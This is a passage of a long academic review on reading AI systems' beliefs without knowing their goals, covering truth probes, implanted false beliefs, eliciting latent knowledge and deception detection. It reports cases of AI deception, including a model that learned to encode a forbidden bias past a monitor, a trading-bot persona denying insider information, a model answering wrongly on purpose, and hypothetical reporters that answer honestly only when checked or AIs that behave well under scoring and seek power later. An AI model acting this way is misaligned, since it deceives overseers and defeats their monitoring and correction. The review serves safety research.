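To build one, the auditor collects a few hundred statements whose truth he already knows, such as "Paris is in France" and "Penguins can fly". He runs each statement through the network and records the activity at one layer when the network reaches the last word. This gives him a list of several thousand numbers, which he labels "true" or "false". The probe gets the numbers and the label but never the statement. The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results, and turns the total into a probability:

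$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Here $x$ is the list of numbers from the network, $w$ is the list of weights, and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until $p$ is close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. Each list of numbers can be treated as a point in a space with several thousand dimensions. The weights define a direction in that space, and $p$ is higher for statements further along it, so researchers call it a "truth direction". The auditor then tests the probe on statements he left out of its training.

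To read an assistant's beliefs about penguins from its internal states, a researcher has to know whether penguins can fly, but doesn't have to know what the assistant wants. Examining internal states therefore seems to offer a way to attribute beliefs to an assistant without knowing its goals.

If the probe does well on the new statements, the network's activity contains information that separates the true ones from the false. That isn't enough to show that the network believes the true ones. The probe may have picked up some other property that usually goes with truth, or the network may never use the information.

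A probe's predictions can also be more accurate than the network's own beliefs. Suppose the auditor trains a probe on old medical records to predict which patients were ill. It may learn to combine signs that the assistant registers but fails to put together, and so give accurate probabilities even if the assistant badly underestimates how likely the disease is. The auditor would then have a better diagnostic tool than the assistant, but he would not have learned what the assistant believes. It is safer to train the probe on simple facts that the assistant presumably knows, and then apply it to the statement that this patient is ill.

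### Three conditions that leave goals out

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions that a representation should meet to count as a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

*Accuracy* requires the representation to be mostly right about subjects on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs, because true beliefs should help explain why the model performs so well. Performing well means performing well at some goal, but it hardly matters which one, since a model with the goal of deceiving people needs true beliefs as much as one with the goal of informing them.

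Accuracy is a weak test on its own, because researchers can apply it only to settled questions, and on those questions many other properties coincide with truth. One such property is being both true and easy to check online. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined a probe that was right about more than 80% of statements of common facts but wasn't detecting truth. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, even when its training included other negated sentences.

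*Coherence* requires the representation to obey logic, or the rules of probability if it comes in degrees. It should also stay the same when someone rewords a statement. A model that represents "the cup is to the right of the dog" as true should do the same for "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even or odd, but a model shouldn't represent both answers as true.

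*Uniformity* requires the same representation to work for every subject. The auditor depends on this if he trains a probe on statements about penguins and then applies it to statements about patients. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. A network that stored its beliefs about each subject differently might still track the truth, but nobody would know where to look for its beliefs about a new subject.

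None of these conditions involves the system's goals. If they were enough for belief, an auditor could identify a system's beliefs without knowing its goals, at least if the system stores those beliefs in a readable form.

### Searching by logic alone

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to read a model's beliefs using only coherence, with a probe that needed no labelled facts. They reasoned that a statement and its negation can't both be true or both be false, and that few other features of a network's activity would share this structure.

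Their method, contrast-consistent search, starts with questions and answers each one both ways. "Is the patient ill? Yes" and "Is the patient ill? No" form a contrast pair. The probe gives the first a probability $p^+$ and the second a probability $p^-$, and training adjusts it to reduce the average over all the pairs of

$$\left(p^+-(1-p^-)\right)^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 for everything, so the second term penalises it unless one of the two probabilities is close to zero. The penalty is only 0.01 for a pair with 0.9 and 0.1, compared with 0.25 for a pair with 0.5 and 0.5.

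On average, the method correctly answered 71% of a varied set of yes-or-no questions, compared with 67% for the models' own answers after the researchers corrected them for a bias towards one answer. But the formula has limits as a way of finding beliefs. It penalises a probe for giving both answers similar probabilities, even if the assistant is undecided. It also can't distinguish truth from falsehood, because swapping the two probabilities in every pair doesn't change the score. Someone has to work out afterwards which output means true, for example by testing the probe on a contradiction.

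Farquhar and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that arbitrary features satisfy the formula as well as truth does. For example, a probe could track whether a patient's file number is even. For patients with even numbers, it would give 1 to "Yes, she is ill" and 0 to "No, she isn't", and for patients with odd numbers, it would do the reverse. The probabilities in every pair add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the probe gets a perfect score even though its output has nothing to do with who is ill.

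So when the method does find truth, something other than the formula must explain why. Truth may have been the most prominent feature in the activity. In experiments, Farquhar and colleagues found that when another feature was more prominent, the probe picked up that feature instead, and they expect later methods of this kind to have the same problem. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains that contrast-consistent search first removes the most prominent difference within each pair, which is that one statement contains "yes" and the other "no". The next most prominent difference may be something other than knowledge.

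Adding more logic would exclude the file numbers but wouldn't solve the problem, because the things that are true in a well-made novel are also consistent, and so are the things that would have been true if Napoleon had won at Waterloo. Herrmann and Levinstein note that truth in some other possible world satisfies coherence just as truth in ours does. The auditor needs some known facts to tie a representation to the actual world, but he still doesn't need to know any goals.

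### Whether the network uses what a probe finds

The fourth condition, *use*, requires the model to rely on the representation as one would rely on a belief when deciding what to say or do. This condition reintroduces goals because, as Herrmann and Levinstein admit, what a system does depends on its goals as well as its beliefs.

Their own example assumes that the model has a goal. In the prompt, a model is leaving the house in the rain, doesn't want to get wet, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers could then alter the network's activity so that it represents "umbrellas help keep people dry" as false. If the model now takes the newspaper, that is evidence that the representation was guiding its choice, but it is good evidence only if the model has adopted the prompt's goal of staying dry.

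Other interventions require fewer assumptions. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked models whether statements such as "Paris is in France" were true, and moved the models' internal activity along a truth direction to see whether the answers changed. This test can show that a representation affects the answer even if the auditor doesn't know whether the model is honest. If we switch the representation of "Paris is in France" from true to false, an honest model's answer will change from "true" to "false", while a model that always gives the wrong answer on purpose will change its answer from "false" to "true". The auditor knows from the probe's training which end of the direction is truth, so he can also learn something about the model's goal from the way its answer changes.

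*Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a similar intervention on the model trained on Othello games. When researchers changed the activity representing a black tile on a certain square so that it represented a white one, the model chose moves that suited a white tile there. The researchers had to know that the model produces legal moves, but not whether it wanted either player to win or wanted anything at all.

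Later work has added evidence that truth directions exist, but they also look more complicated. According to Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede's review in *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, Marks and Tegmark found that large enough models represent truth along a clear direction that carries over between sets of statements. Another group found two directions. One separates true from false statements generally, and the other reverses when a statement contains a negation. The two agree on affirmative statements, so a probe trained only on those could easily confuse them, which would explain why earlier probes failed on negation. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* notes that shifting a model's internal activity along a truth direction changes which statements the model judges to be true.

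Most of this evidence is about how models judge simple statements. It is much less clear that the same directions guide a model's actions in a long task. Friedman and Duede find no consensus on whether such models have beliefs. In the hospital example, the important experiment would be to alter the assistant's representation of "this patient is ill" and see whether the assistant orders a test.

### Implanting a belief and looking for its effects

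Researchers can also try to create a belief in an AI themselves. They then know which belief to look for, and can check whether different measures of it give the same result.

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, implanted 24 false claims, one at a time, in the model Llama 3.3 70B. The claims ranged from the plausible, such as that the golfer Dustin Johnson turned down a move to the LIV tour in 2022, to the absurd, such as that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. Their main method was synthetic document fine-tuning. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents as if the claim were true, and the researchers trained Llama on these and 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared this method with putting the claim in a persuasive prompt and with directly editing the parts of the network that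 store a fact.

Direct editing worked poorly in an earlier case that Chalmers describes. Researchers edited a model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, but it didn't complete the sentence "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower".

Models applied claims to related questions whether they had learned them from prompting or fine-tuning. To test whether the models would keep these claims under pressure, Slocum and colleagues told them that their training had included something false and that they should answer from first principles, and had another model argue with them over four turns. The fine-tuned models mostly kept to what they had learned, except for some of the most absurd claims, while the prompted ones often gave way. Letting a fine-tuned model think for longer made little difference. One that had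 learned that cakes bake best at 450°F, not 350°F, mentioned in its reasoning that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F.

Most of these measures assume something about what the model is trying to do:

| Measure | Example | What it assumes about the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Practical tasks | Write code for a smart oven | The model wants the oven to bake cakes well |
| Consequences of the claim | Describe safety rules in commercial bakeries | The model wants to answer correctly |
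| Rough estimates | Estimate a bakery's maintenance budget | The model wants to answer correctly |
| Direct challenge | Defend the claim in a debate | The model wants to say what it thinks, not to agree or to keep up a story |
| Truth probe | Read the activity for "cakes bake best at 450°F" | Nothing |

A model that believed 350°F was right but wanted to burn people's cakes would also set the oven to 450°F. Comparison with the original model makes this explanation unlikely. The original model sets ovens to 350°F, and reading thousands of documents about baking could easily change a model's beliefs about cakes but would be a strange way to make it malicious. So the researchers can assume that the model's goal hasn't changed. They don't have to identify that goal exactly, as long as oven temperatures matter to it. The hospital's auditor can't make this comparison, because nobody implanted the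 assistant's opinion about the disease.

The model might also be pretending. To test this, Slocum and colleagues told an unaltered model to pretend that a claim was true. It did well on direct questions but badly when also told to scrutinise its own reasoning, whereas the fine-tuned models did well in both cases. This is good evidence against a pretence that a model will drop when asked, but a model that kept pretending would also pass.

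The probes don't depend on the model's cooperation, but their results were mixed. An ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions, classified most of the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. It did this for both the fine-tuned and the prompted models, although the prompted models often abandoned the claims when challenged.

Slocum and colleagues then looked for a probe that could detect the implanted claims. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects on which they had implanted nothing. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. The probes detected most of the false claims, but they missed all the ones about events after the model's original training data ended, and three out of five about earlier events that were false but not absurd.

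The model may believe a claim even when a probe flags it. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probe may have learned to recognise this difference. Similarly, a historian might remember which facts she learned from a sensational book without doubting any of them.

These measures can also give conflicting results for a single model. A model that had learned the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as an error when criticising a text that stated it. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, which repeats some earlier experiments of this kind, concludes that language models have a collection of belief-like tendencies rather than crisp, easily checked beliefs. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* used probes to test whether an implanted belief spreads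 to related ones. For example, learning that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 should make it seem more likely that textbooks will change in 2026. The results, from two small Llama models, were mixed.

### Keeping a log of a system's thoughts

Chalmers proposes a much more ambitious use of internal evidence, which he calls thought logging. A thought logger would use facts about an AI's computation, and perhaps its surroundings, to produce a running list of its attitudes. In his example, a chess program's log records the goal of winning, a credence of 0.8 that a certain queen move would win, the goal of making that move, and then the move. A log for the hospital's assistant could show directly whether it had a credence of 0.05 with assistant A's values or a credence of 0.5 with assistant B's values.

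A log of an AI's internal states needs to record the attitude as well as its content, because an AI that represents a war might believe that one has begun or aim to start one. A truth probe helps somewhat to distinguish the two, because beliefs should change with the facts in a way that goals needn't.

Chalmers thinks probing doesn't obviously extend to goals. An auditor can train a truth probe because he knows many facts about the world. To train a goal probe in the same way, he would need many examples where he already knew the model's goals. With present methods, he might fill in some of the beliefs in the log while leaving the goals blank. Chalmers still finds it plausible that combining to produce action is part of what belief and desire are.

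*Can we propositionally interpret AI Agents?*, a 2026 conference abstract, objects that the indeterminacy Quine and Davidson found in interpreting people would affect thought logs too. If interpretationism is true, several incompatible logs may be equally correct, and which one a thought logger produces may depend on its designers' choices. The abstract concludes that anyone who wants a unique log must either give up interpretationism or defend much stricter rules of interpretation. Representationalists, who already reject interpretationism, will say that a log is correct if it records the representations the system really has, whether or not another log would interpret the system equally well.

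This doesn't guarantee a unique log for every system. A program that stores only the products of credence and utility has no separate credence to record. But we may be able to use internal evidence to choose between two logs that describe the same situation equally well. For example, we could describe an Othello board in terms of black and white tiles or in terms of the current player's tiles and the opponent's. On any one turn, the two descriptions divide up the tiles identically, yet Friedman and Duede report that probes give very different results depending on which one researchers use. They take this as a warning that researchers may project their own concepts onto a model. It also suggests that a network's internal states can fit one description better than the other.

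### Belief and acceptance

Friedman and Duede worry, more specifically, that a probe can't distinguish belief from acceptance. To accept something, in the sense they take from the philosopher Michael Bratman, is to treat it as settled when deciding how to act, whether or not one believes it. Suppose a patient vaguely remembers reacting badly to penicillin as a child. Her doctor thinks she is probably not allergic but treats her as if she were, and prescribes something else. If she later has an infection that only penicillin can cure, he may stop treating her as allergic. He would then have changed what he accepts, because the stakes are different, without changing his opinion about her allergy.

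An accepted claim can guide action, fit with other claims and apply to many subjects, so it may meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions for belief. Friedman and Duede argue that to tell acceptance from belief, we have to see what happens when the evidence or the stakes change. Belief should respond to evidence and stay much the same when only the stakes change. They think current probes are too coarse to show this, and that designing a suitable set of examples would be a research project in itself.

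The experiments on implanted claims give their worry some support. An ordinary truth probe gave similar readings for models that held on to a claim under challenge and for prompted models that readily dropped it. The prompted models seem more like cases of acceptance. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an intermediate case, in which a model was trained on a few hundred documents for each claim, with the claim in the system prompt, so that it would learn to take such claims for granted when they appeared there. This worked better than prompting the original model, but the resulting beliefs gave way more easily in long arguments than those of models trained on 10,000 documents about a single claim.

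A representationalist can reply that the auditor can change the stakes while watching the probe. He could give the assistant the same patient's notes many times, varying how expensive or painful he says the test is and how dangerous he says the disease is if untreated. If the reading for "this patient is ill" changes only when he changes the notes, that is evidence that the probe measures a belief, but if it rises and falls with the stakes, the probe isn't simply measuring a belief. He could then alter the representation directly and see whether the assistant orders more or fewer tests.

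For this experiment, the experimenter needs to know only that the assistant cares about something he is varying, not how much it minds testing or whether it cares about the patient or the hospital's budget. If it were indifferent to everything he varies, an acceptance would stay the same too. He can check that it cares by looking at its decisions. If it orders a different number of tests when he describes the test as painful, the pain matters to it, whether it wants to spare patients or to hurt them.

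These checks would not rule out that the assistant has a strong aversion to missing an illness, unaffected by anything in the prompt, and that the probe measures its credence multiplied by that aversion. But if the auditor trained the probe on statements about penguins and capital cities, and it works equally well on statements about patients, it is unlikely to be measuring anything that includes how bad an illness would be.

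Assistant C, which divides the odds of disease by 19 before it decides, is a harder case. Its network would contain both the credence of 0.5 that it works out from the notes and the figure of 0.05 that it acts on. Both change with the evidence but not with the stakes, and altering either one changes the decision. An auditor who found only the 0.05 would conclude that C thinks the disease unlikely. To work out which number is C's belief, the auditor would have to check what else each one affects. If altering the 0.5 also changes what C writes in the patient's file and how soon it asks to see her again, while altering the 0.05 changes only whether it orders the test, then the 0.5 is the better candidate for what C believes.

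## What this means for making AI safe by eliciting its beliefs

Even if the auditor worked out which state in the assistant's network was its belief about the disease, he couldn't repeat the investigation for every question a doctor might ask. Training the assistant to answer questions about what it already knows would be more useful. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a group that does theoretical research on AI safety, explained why this may be hard and named the problem "eliciting latent knowledge".

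### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI that protects a diamond in a vault. The vault has a camera and many devices for stopping thieves, which are too complicated for the owners to operate. One part of the AI, the predictor, takes the recent footage and a sequence of actions the vault could take, and predicts what the camera will show. The owners rate samples of this predicted footage, a model learns to imitate their ratings, and the AI searches for the actions whose predicted footage would get the highest rating.

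The footage can look good even if the diamond is gone. Some sequence of actions might let a thief take it and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The owners could install more cameras, but a powerful enough search might find actions that fool those too. Christiano and colleagues think it would be dangerous to rely on adding more and more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

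The predictor seems to know something the owners don't. It could hardly predict that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft without working out that something would block the view. If the owners could ask "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" and get an answer based on what the predictor had worked out, they could reject the plan without having to ask what the AI wanted. Christiano and colleagues stress that such questions are about the outside world, not about what the AI is "trying" to do.

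To get these answers, the owners add a *reporter*, a second output that shares the predictor's computation and answers questions in plain language. They train it on simple cases where they are sure what happened, including some obvious tampering. They hope it will also answer correctly when they can't tell what happened.

### Two reporters with the same score

At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. For example, the predictor might track what is at each point in space, while the owners think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or abroad. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and reports which of those places it is in. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the actions.

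| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A clever thief takes it | A diamond | No | Yes |

The training cases are all like the first two rows, so the owners can't tell from a reporter's score which kind it is. If they mislabel some cases, the human simulator will score better because it copies their mistakes.

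Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution through a game where one side proposes a training method and the other describes a case where it would fail. One proposal is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the other owners, and then label the footage using her own knowledge of what happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, but one that makes the best inferences a person could make would get them right and still miss a theft that relied on physics nobody understands.

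Another proposal is to favour reporters that use little computation, in the hope that translating takes less than simulating a person. In the counterexample, a thief tampers with the camera first and then steals the diamond only if he is sure that nobody will notice. The owners will believe the diamond is safe whether or not he steals it, so a reporter can save time by answering as soon as their belief is clear, before it is settled whether he steals the diamond.

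The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator answers "yes" in both the first and third rows, while the direct translator gives different answers. But a bad reporter could vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories that fit the footage.

This problem would remain even if the owners were certain that the predictor had no goals, because they would still have to find out which reporter they had trained. Searching the network for something that obeys logic, as contrast-consistent search does, wouldn't help either, because the conclusions of a careful but deceived observer are also consistent. So not knowing an AI's goals is only one of the obstacles to extracting its beliefs.

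### ARC's programme in 2025 and 2026

In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that the problem had a solution that would work however training shaped the AI. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) recalls that the original problem made philosophical sense but was hard to turn into experiments on current models. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* says the group reorganised its work in 2025 around the more concrete aim of understanding a network's outputs better than random sampling can.

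Sampling means running a network on many inputs and counting how often it does something. It is a poor way to find behaviour that is very rare or that appears only outside tests. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to estimate how a network behaves by analysing its weights instead. ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every type of network, some method of this kind performs at least as well as sampling on random networks of that type. ARC's 2026 paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports a method that estimates the average output of one simple type of network more accurately than sampling does, without running the network. These networks had random weights, though, so they had no knowledge to elicit.

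In June 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Michael Winer's personal account of its plan. ARC would watch structure appear in a network during training, use it to estimate how often the network would do something catastrophic, and train the network to lower that estimate. The plan also has to specify what counts as good behaviour, which Winer considers its most neglected part. The piece closest to the diamond problem is a method for telling whether an output looks good for the right reasons. Winer says he can't even begin to explain how it would work, and that work on it is mostly on hold.

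Critics doubt that explaining a network's performance would reveal a plan to misbehave later. One objection in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that such a plan may contribute nothing to performance in training, so an explanation would have to cover it without also covering everything else that doesn't matter to performance. Someone who has returned to ARC replied that the group has much clearer answers to most of these questions than it had in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside assessment, describes the target as failures so rare that no amount of sampling would find them.

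Paul Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He hopes the work will help predict, for example, that a model's answers will become less accurate outside training because it tells the truth only when it believes it is being trained. ARC has moved away from training reporters, but it still wants to know when an AI's answers will stop matching what it knows.

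### From beliefs to safety

Suppose that someone did find a way to train direct translators. Would overseers then be able to use an AI safely without knowing what it wants? The argument that they would runs as follows:

1. The AI has beliefs about the things its overseers care about.
2. The overseers can extract these beliefs without knowing the AI's goals.
3. With these beliefs, the overseers can judge any action the AI proposes.
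4. The overseers can act on their judgement.
5. So the overseers can use the AI safely without knowing its goals.

The first premise is plausible for a system that predicts the consequences of actions well. A philosopher who thinks that belief requires desire may deny that a pure predictor has any beliefs, but the argument would work just as well with "information that the AI uses to make predictions" in place of "beliefs". Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but one of their informal criteria is that some feature of the AI's computation reliably varies with a fact and lowers the AI's training loss because it does. The loss measures what training penalised, which needn't reflect what the AI wants, so an overseer can apply this criterion without knowing the AI's goals.

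The premise is less plausible where the AI and its overseers use different concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine overseers who think bad air, or "miasma", causes flu, and an AI that knows about viruses. If ten guests fall ill after a party, the researchers would like the AI to say there was miasma, since something real is causing what the overseers call miasma. If a terrorist poisoned the guests, it should say there was none. But it isn't clear that the AI believes anything about miasma. Christiano and colleagues therefore limit themselves to questions whose answer would be obvious to anyone who knew what had happened, such as whether the diamond is in the vault.

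The two reporters already make the second premise doubtful, and the AI's goals may create further difficulties. But the proposal also needs the third premise, the one that makes it attractive, to be true.

### Letting the overseers' values do the judging

The expected-utility rule uses credences and utilities, but they don't have to come from the same agent. A doctor could take her credence from the assistant and use her own utilities. Suppose she assigns −10 to leaving an ill patient untested, 0 to leaving a healthy patient untested, and −1 to any test. If the credence in the disease is $p$, not testing has an expected utility of $-10p$, so she should order the test whenever $p$ is above 0.1.

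Assistant A, with a credence of 0.05, and assistant B, with a credence of 0.5, would both have sent the patient home. If the doctor extracts A's credence, she will send the patient home. If she extracts B's, she will order the test, because not testing would be worth −5 to her. She doesn't need to know that B assigned such a low utility to testing healthy patients, because her decision doesn't depend on B's utilities. Likewise, the owners of the diamond already know that they want to keep it, so they only need to know where it will be.

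A critic could accept this for diamonds and blood tests but doubt that overseers could judge a plan whose effects last for decades and involve things they have never heard of. Christiano and colleagues reply that overseers can judge such a plan indirectly. An overseer can compare the possible versions of herself tomorrow, depending on what the AI does today, and choose the one she would most trust to decide what happens next. If one has eaten and another has missed a meal, she may prefer the first. That version then chooses among her own possible successors, and so on, until one of them knows enough to judge the whole plan.

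In practice, the AI would have to predict what these people would say and answer plain questions about them, such as whether the woman on camera is an impostor. It wouldn't need to predict their opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues think it could mostly keep people safe, preserve their options and wait for them to decide what they want. All the values would come from the people in the sequence. The AI could have any goals, or none, as long as its answers were honest and the overseers used them.

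Small errors could add up along the sequence, but Christiano and colleagues point out that people already run this risk when their choices today affect who they become. They worry more about subtle manipulation. Suppose a marketer shows a woman a ten-second advert that leads her, five years later, to devote her life to making paperclips. Questions about her health and safety wouldn't reveal anything wrong. But before watching, she would have been just as happy to see any of a hundred other adverts, and in nearly all of those futures she would think a world full of paperclips a bad outcome. She could therefore discount the one future in which she approves of it, without understanding how the advert worked. Christiano and colleagues don't know whether an AI could answer so many questions about what would have happened otherwise.

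Another difficulty with predicting an action's results without knowing the AI's goals is that the results may depend on what the AI does next. For example, the assistant might ask for permission to order tests without a doctor's approval. Whether this would be good for patients depends on which tests it would order, which depends on what it wants. A defender of the argument can reply that the assistant may have beliefs about its own future behaviour. If the doctor can extract those beliefs, she can find out that it would leave many ill patients untested, and refuse permission. She doesn't need to know its goals beforehand, though she will learn something about them. But this works only if the assistant can predict its own behaviour accurately, including in situations it has never faced.

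### Where the AI's goals come back in

Which internal state the overseers should extract may depend on the AI's goals. The choice is easy in the diamond example because the designers built the predictor separately from the search for actions, so its numbers represent what will happen rather than how good it would be. Developers don't build language models in separate parts like this. A language model might store only the products of its credences and utilities, leaving no credence for a reporter to translate. Or it might contain two figures, as assistant C does. If a reporter gave the doctor the figure C acts on, she would send home a patient who C thinks is as likely to be ill as not.

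A reporter may also acquire goals from what its trainers reward. The owners want it to tell the truth, but they can reward only answers they judge to be true. It might come to aim at approval, or to care what the owners do with its answers. We have seen that an agent with a stake in the number it reports does best by reporting a number that differs from its credence. The owners could limit rewards to cases where they can check the answer, but a reporter that could recognise those cases might be accurate in all of them and say whatever it liked in the rest. Its record on the checkable cases would match an honest reporter's, so only a claim about its goals would distinguish the two.

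The fourth premise depends on who carries out the action. If the doctor asks the assistant for a probability and then orders the test herself, the assistant's goals can affect the outcome only through its answer. An assistant that orders tests itself could truthfully tell her that the disease is likely, and then not order the test even after she says the patient should have it. This is one reason to prefer systems that only answer questions, which is what Bengio and colleagues intended their Scientist AI to do. But a company may want an AI that acts quickly, without waiting for approval.

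The usual way to get an AI that acts as its overseers would wish is to train it on their judgements. Christiano and colleagues admit that this last step could fail even if everything before it worked perfectly. Training might produce an AI that behaves well while its trainers are scoring it but seeks power once people are using it. They think the techniques for preferring honest reporters would probably also help prevent this, since both problems require choosing between an honest system and a dishonest one with the same score. Even if they are right, extracting beliefs would not by itself make an acting AI safe, because someone would still have to influence its goals.

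### Why deception requires both

Overseers who can't extract an AI's beliefs directly might settle for knowing when it is deceiving them. A developer could train a probe to detect deception, but testing it would require examples that are definitely deceptive or definitely honest. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet have such examples, because calling an act strategic deception requires a claim about the model's goals as well as its beliefs.

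They borrow a classification from research on animals. A stick insect's body misleads birds, but the insect does nothing to mislead them. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden, without thinking about whether its owner will believe that it needs to go out. A poker player who bluffs bets high because of what he expects his opponent to believe. Of these three, only the poker player is deceiving strategically. An observer could test whether a particular dog is also doing so by having its owner look sceptical. If the dog goes on whining in the same way, it has probably just learned a habit.

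It can be hard to tell which of these an AI resembles. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for another copy of the model, which decided whether to grant the loans. Training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, but a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to hide what it was doing, or picked up a habit of describing them harshly. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely in such a narrow task, but say that being sure would take further investigation.

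In other cases a researcher may know what a model believes but not what it wants. One dataset asked models a multiple-choice question about viruses, told them that the right answer would help the user build a biological weapon and a wrong answer would ruin the project, and asked for a single letter. A model that normally answered correctly but now answered wrongly seemed to be deceiving the user. But Gemma 3 27B, a model from Google, often gave its wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It is more natural to think that it wanted to refuse and also to follow the instruction to reply with a letter. (The dataset's creators have since made it less heavy-handed.)

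Many experiments also give the model a part to play. In a popular one, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which receives an illegal tip, chooses whether to trade on it, and then has to tell its manager whether it had inside information. If Alpha denies having any, the model may be trying to deceive someone, or it may be writing dialogue for a character who is, just as a novelist can write a convincing swindler without wanting to fool her readers.

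Observers of animals know roughly what the animals want, and they can also see when an animal acts against a signal it has just given. A chatbot can rarely do this because it only writes. If it says opposite things in two conversations, it isn't obvious which it believes. A coding agent also takes actions, which observers can compare with its statements. For example, it might claim that it left a file alone when the logs show that it deleted the file.

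Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems. One is to look for lies instead of deception. The other four keep deception as the target:

| Workaround | Why it might help | What remains difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Read the model's written reasoning | Present models struggle to carry out complex deception without writing out a plan | A detector might only learn to recognise talk about deceiving, and future models might deceive without writing it down |
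| Train a known belief into the model | Researchers would know what the model believes when it says otherwise | They still have to check that it holds the belief, which is harder if they also train it to hide it |
| Study deception that arises naturally | Agents take real actions that can contradict what they say | There are more possible explanations of what they do |
| Train detectors on simple cases and hope they work on complex ones | Methods in machine learning often do generalise in this way | Nobody can confirm it without clear examples of complex deception |

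These are reasonable things to try, and Smith and colleagues think they are worth pursuing. The second is the most interesting for the question of independence because it would fix the belief in advance. But even if a researcher knew that a model believed a drug was dangerous, and the model told a patient the drug was safe, the researcher would still have to work out whether the model was trying to mislead the patient, obeying an instruction or playing a part.

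### Lying as a weaker target

If lying is stating something one believes to be false, whether a statement is a lie depends only on what the speaker believes. The assistant would be lying if it told a patient that she was probably healthy while it thought she was probably ill. To identify the lie, the auditor wouldn't have to know whether the assistant wanted to comfort her, please the doctor or save the hospital money.

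MASK, a benchmark that Ren and colleagues released in 2025, applies this idea. It tries to establish what a model believes, puts the model under pressure to say something else, and checks whether its statement contradicts the belief. In some tests, the prompt itself supplies the relevant fact. One prompt casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows that the facility has had a security breach. The President asks whether the documents are secure, and MASK counts the answer as dishonest if it contradicts the facts in the prompt.

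When Smith and colleagues gave this prompt to Gemini 2.5 Pro, it assured the President that the documents were safe, but it also described itself snapping to attention with adrenaline in its veins, as if it were writing a thriller. They also asked several models whether MASK's prompts resembled real use, and the larger and newer models generally found most of them unconvincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Asking directly may have caused some of this suspicion, but most of the models were much less suspicious when asked the same question about prompts from real users.

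If Gemini was writing a story, it isn't clear that it lied. An actor playing Macbeth says many things he believes to be false, but he isn't lying to the audience because he isn't asserting them. To decide whether the model was asserting something, the auditor has to ask what it was trying to do by writing those words. So although the definition of lying doesn't mention goals, the word "stating" seems to imply one. Establishing a lie still requires less than establishing deception, because the auditor only has to know that the model meant its words as a sincere-sounding answer, not what it hoped to achieve with them.

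A second difficulty is that the prompt may have changed the model's belief. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, it said that it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to get any other answer without strong evidence or something close to a trick. The effect disappeared when they told Gemini only to *pretend* to be Qwen. Models playing parts in MASK almost always gave their real identity when told they could stop roleplaying. Smith and colleagues conclude that the first prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, a test that compared Gemini's answer with what it says in an ordinary conversation would count an honest mistake as a lie.

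A lie detector would also miss deception that uses only true statements. The assistant could reassure an ill patient by listing all her normal results and leaving out the worrying one. Smith and colleagues suggest asking further questions and applying the lie detector to the answers. If a doctor asks whether any result was abnormal, the assistant must say yes, refuse to answer or lie.

### Models that recognise a test

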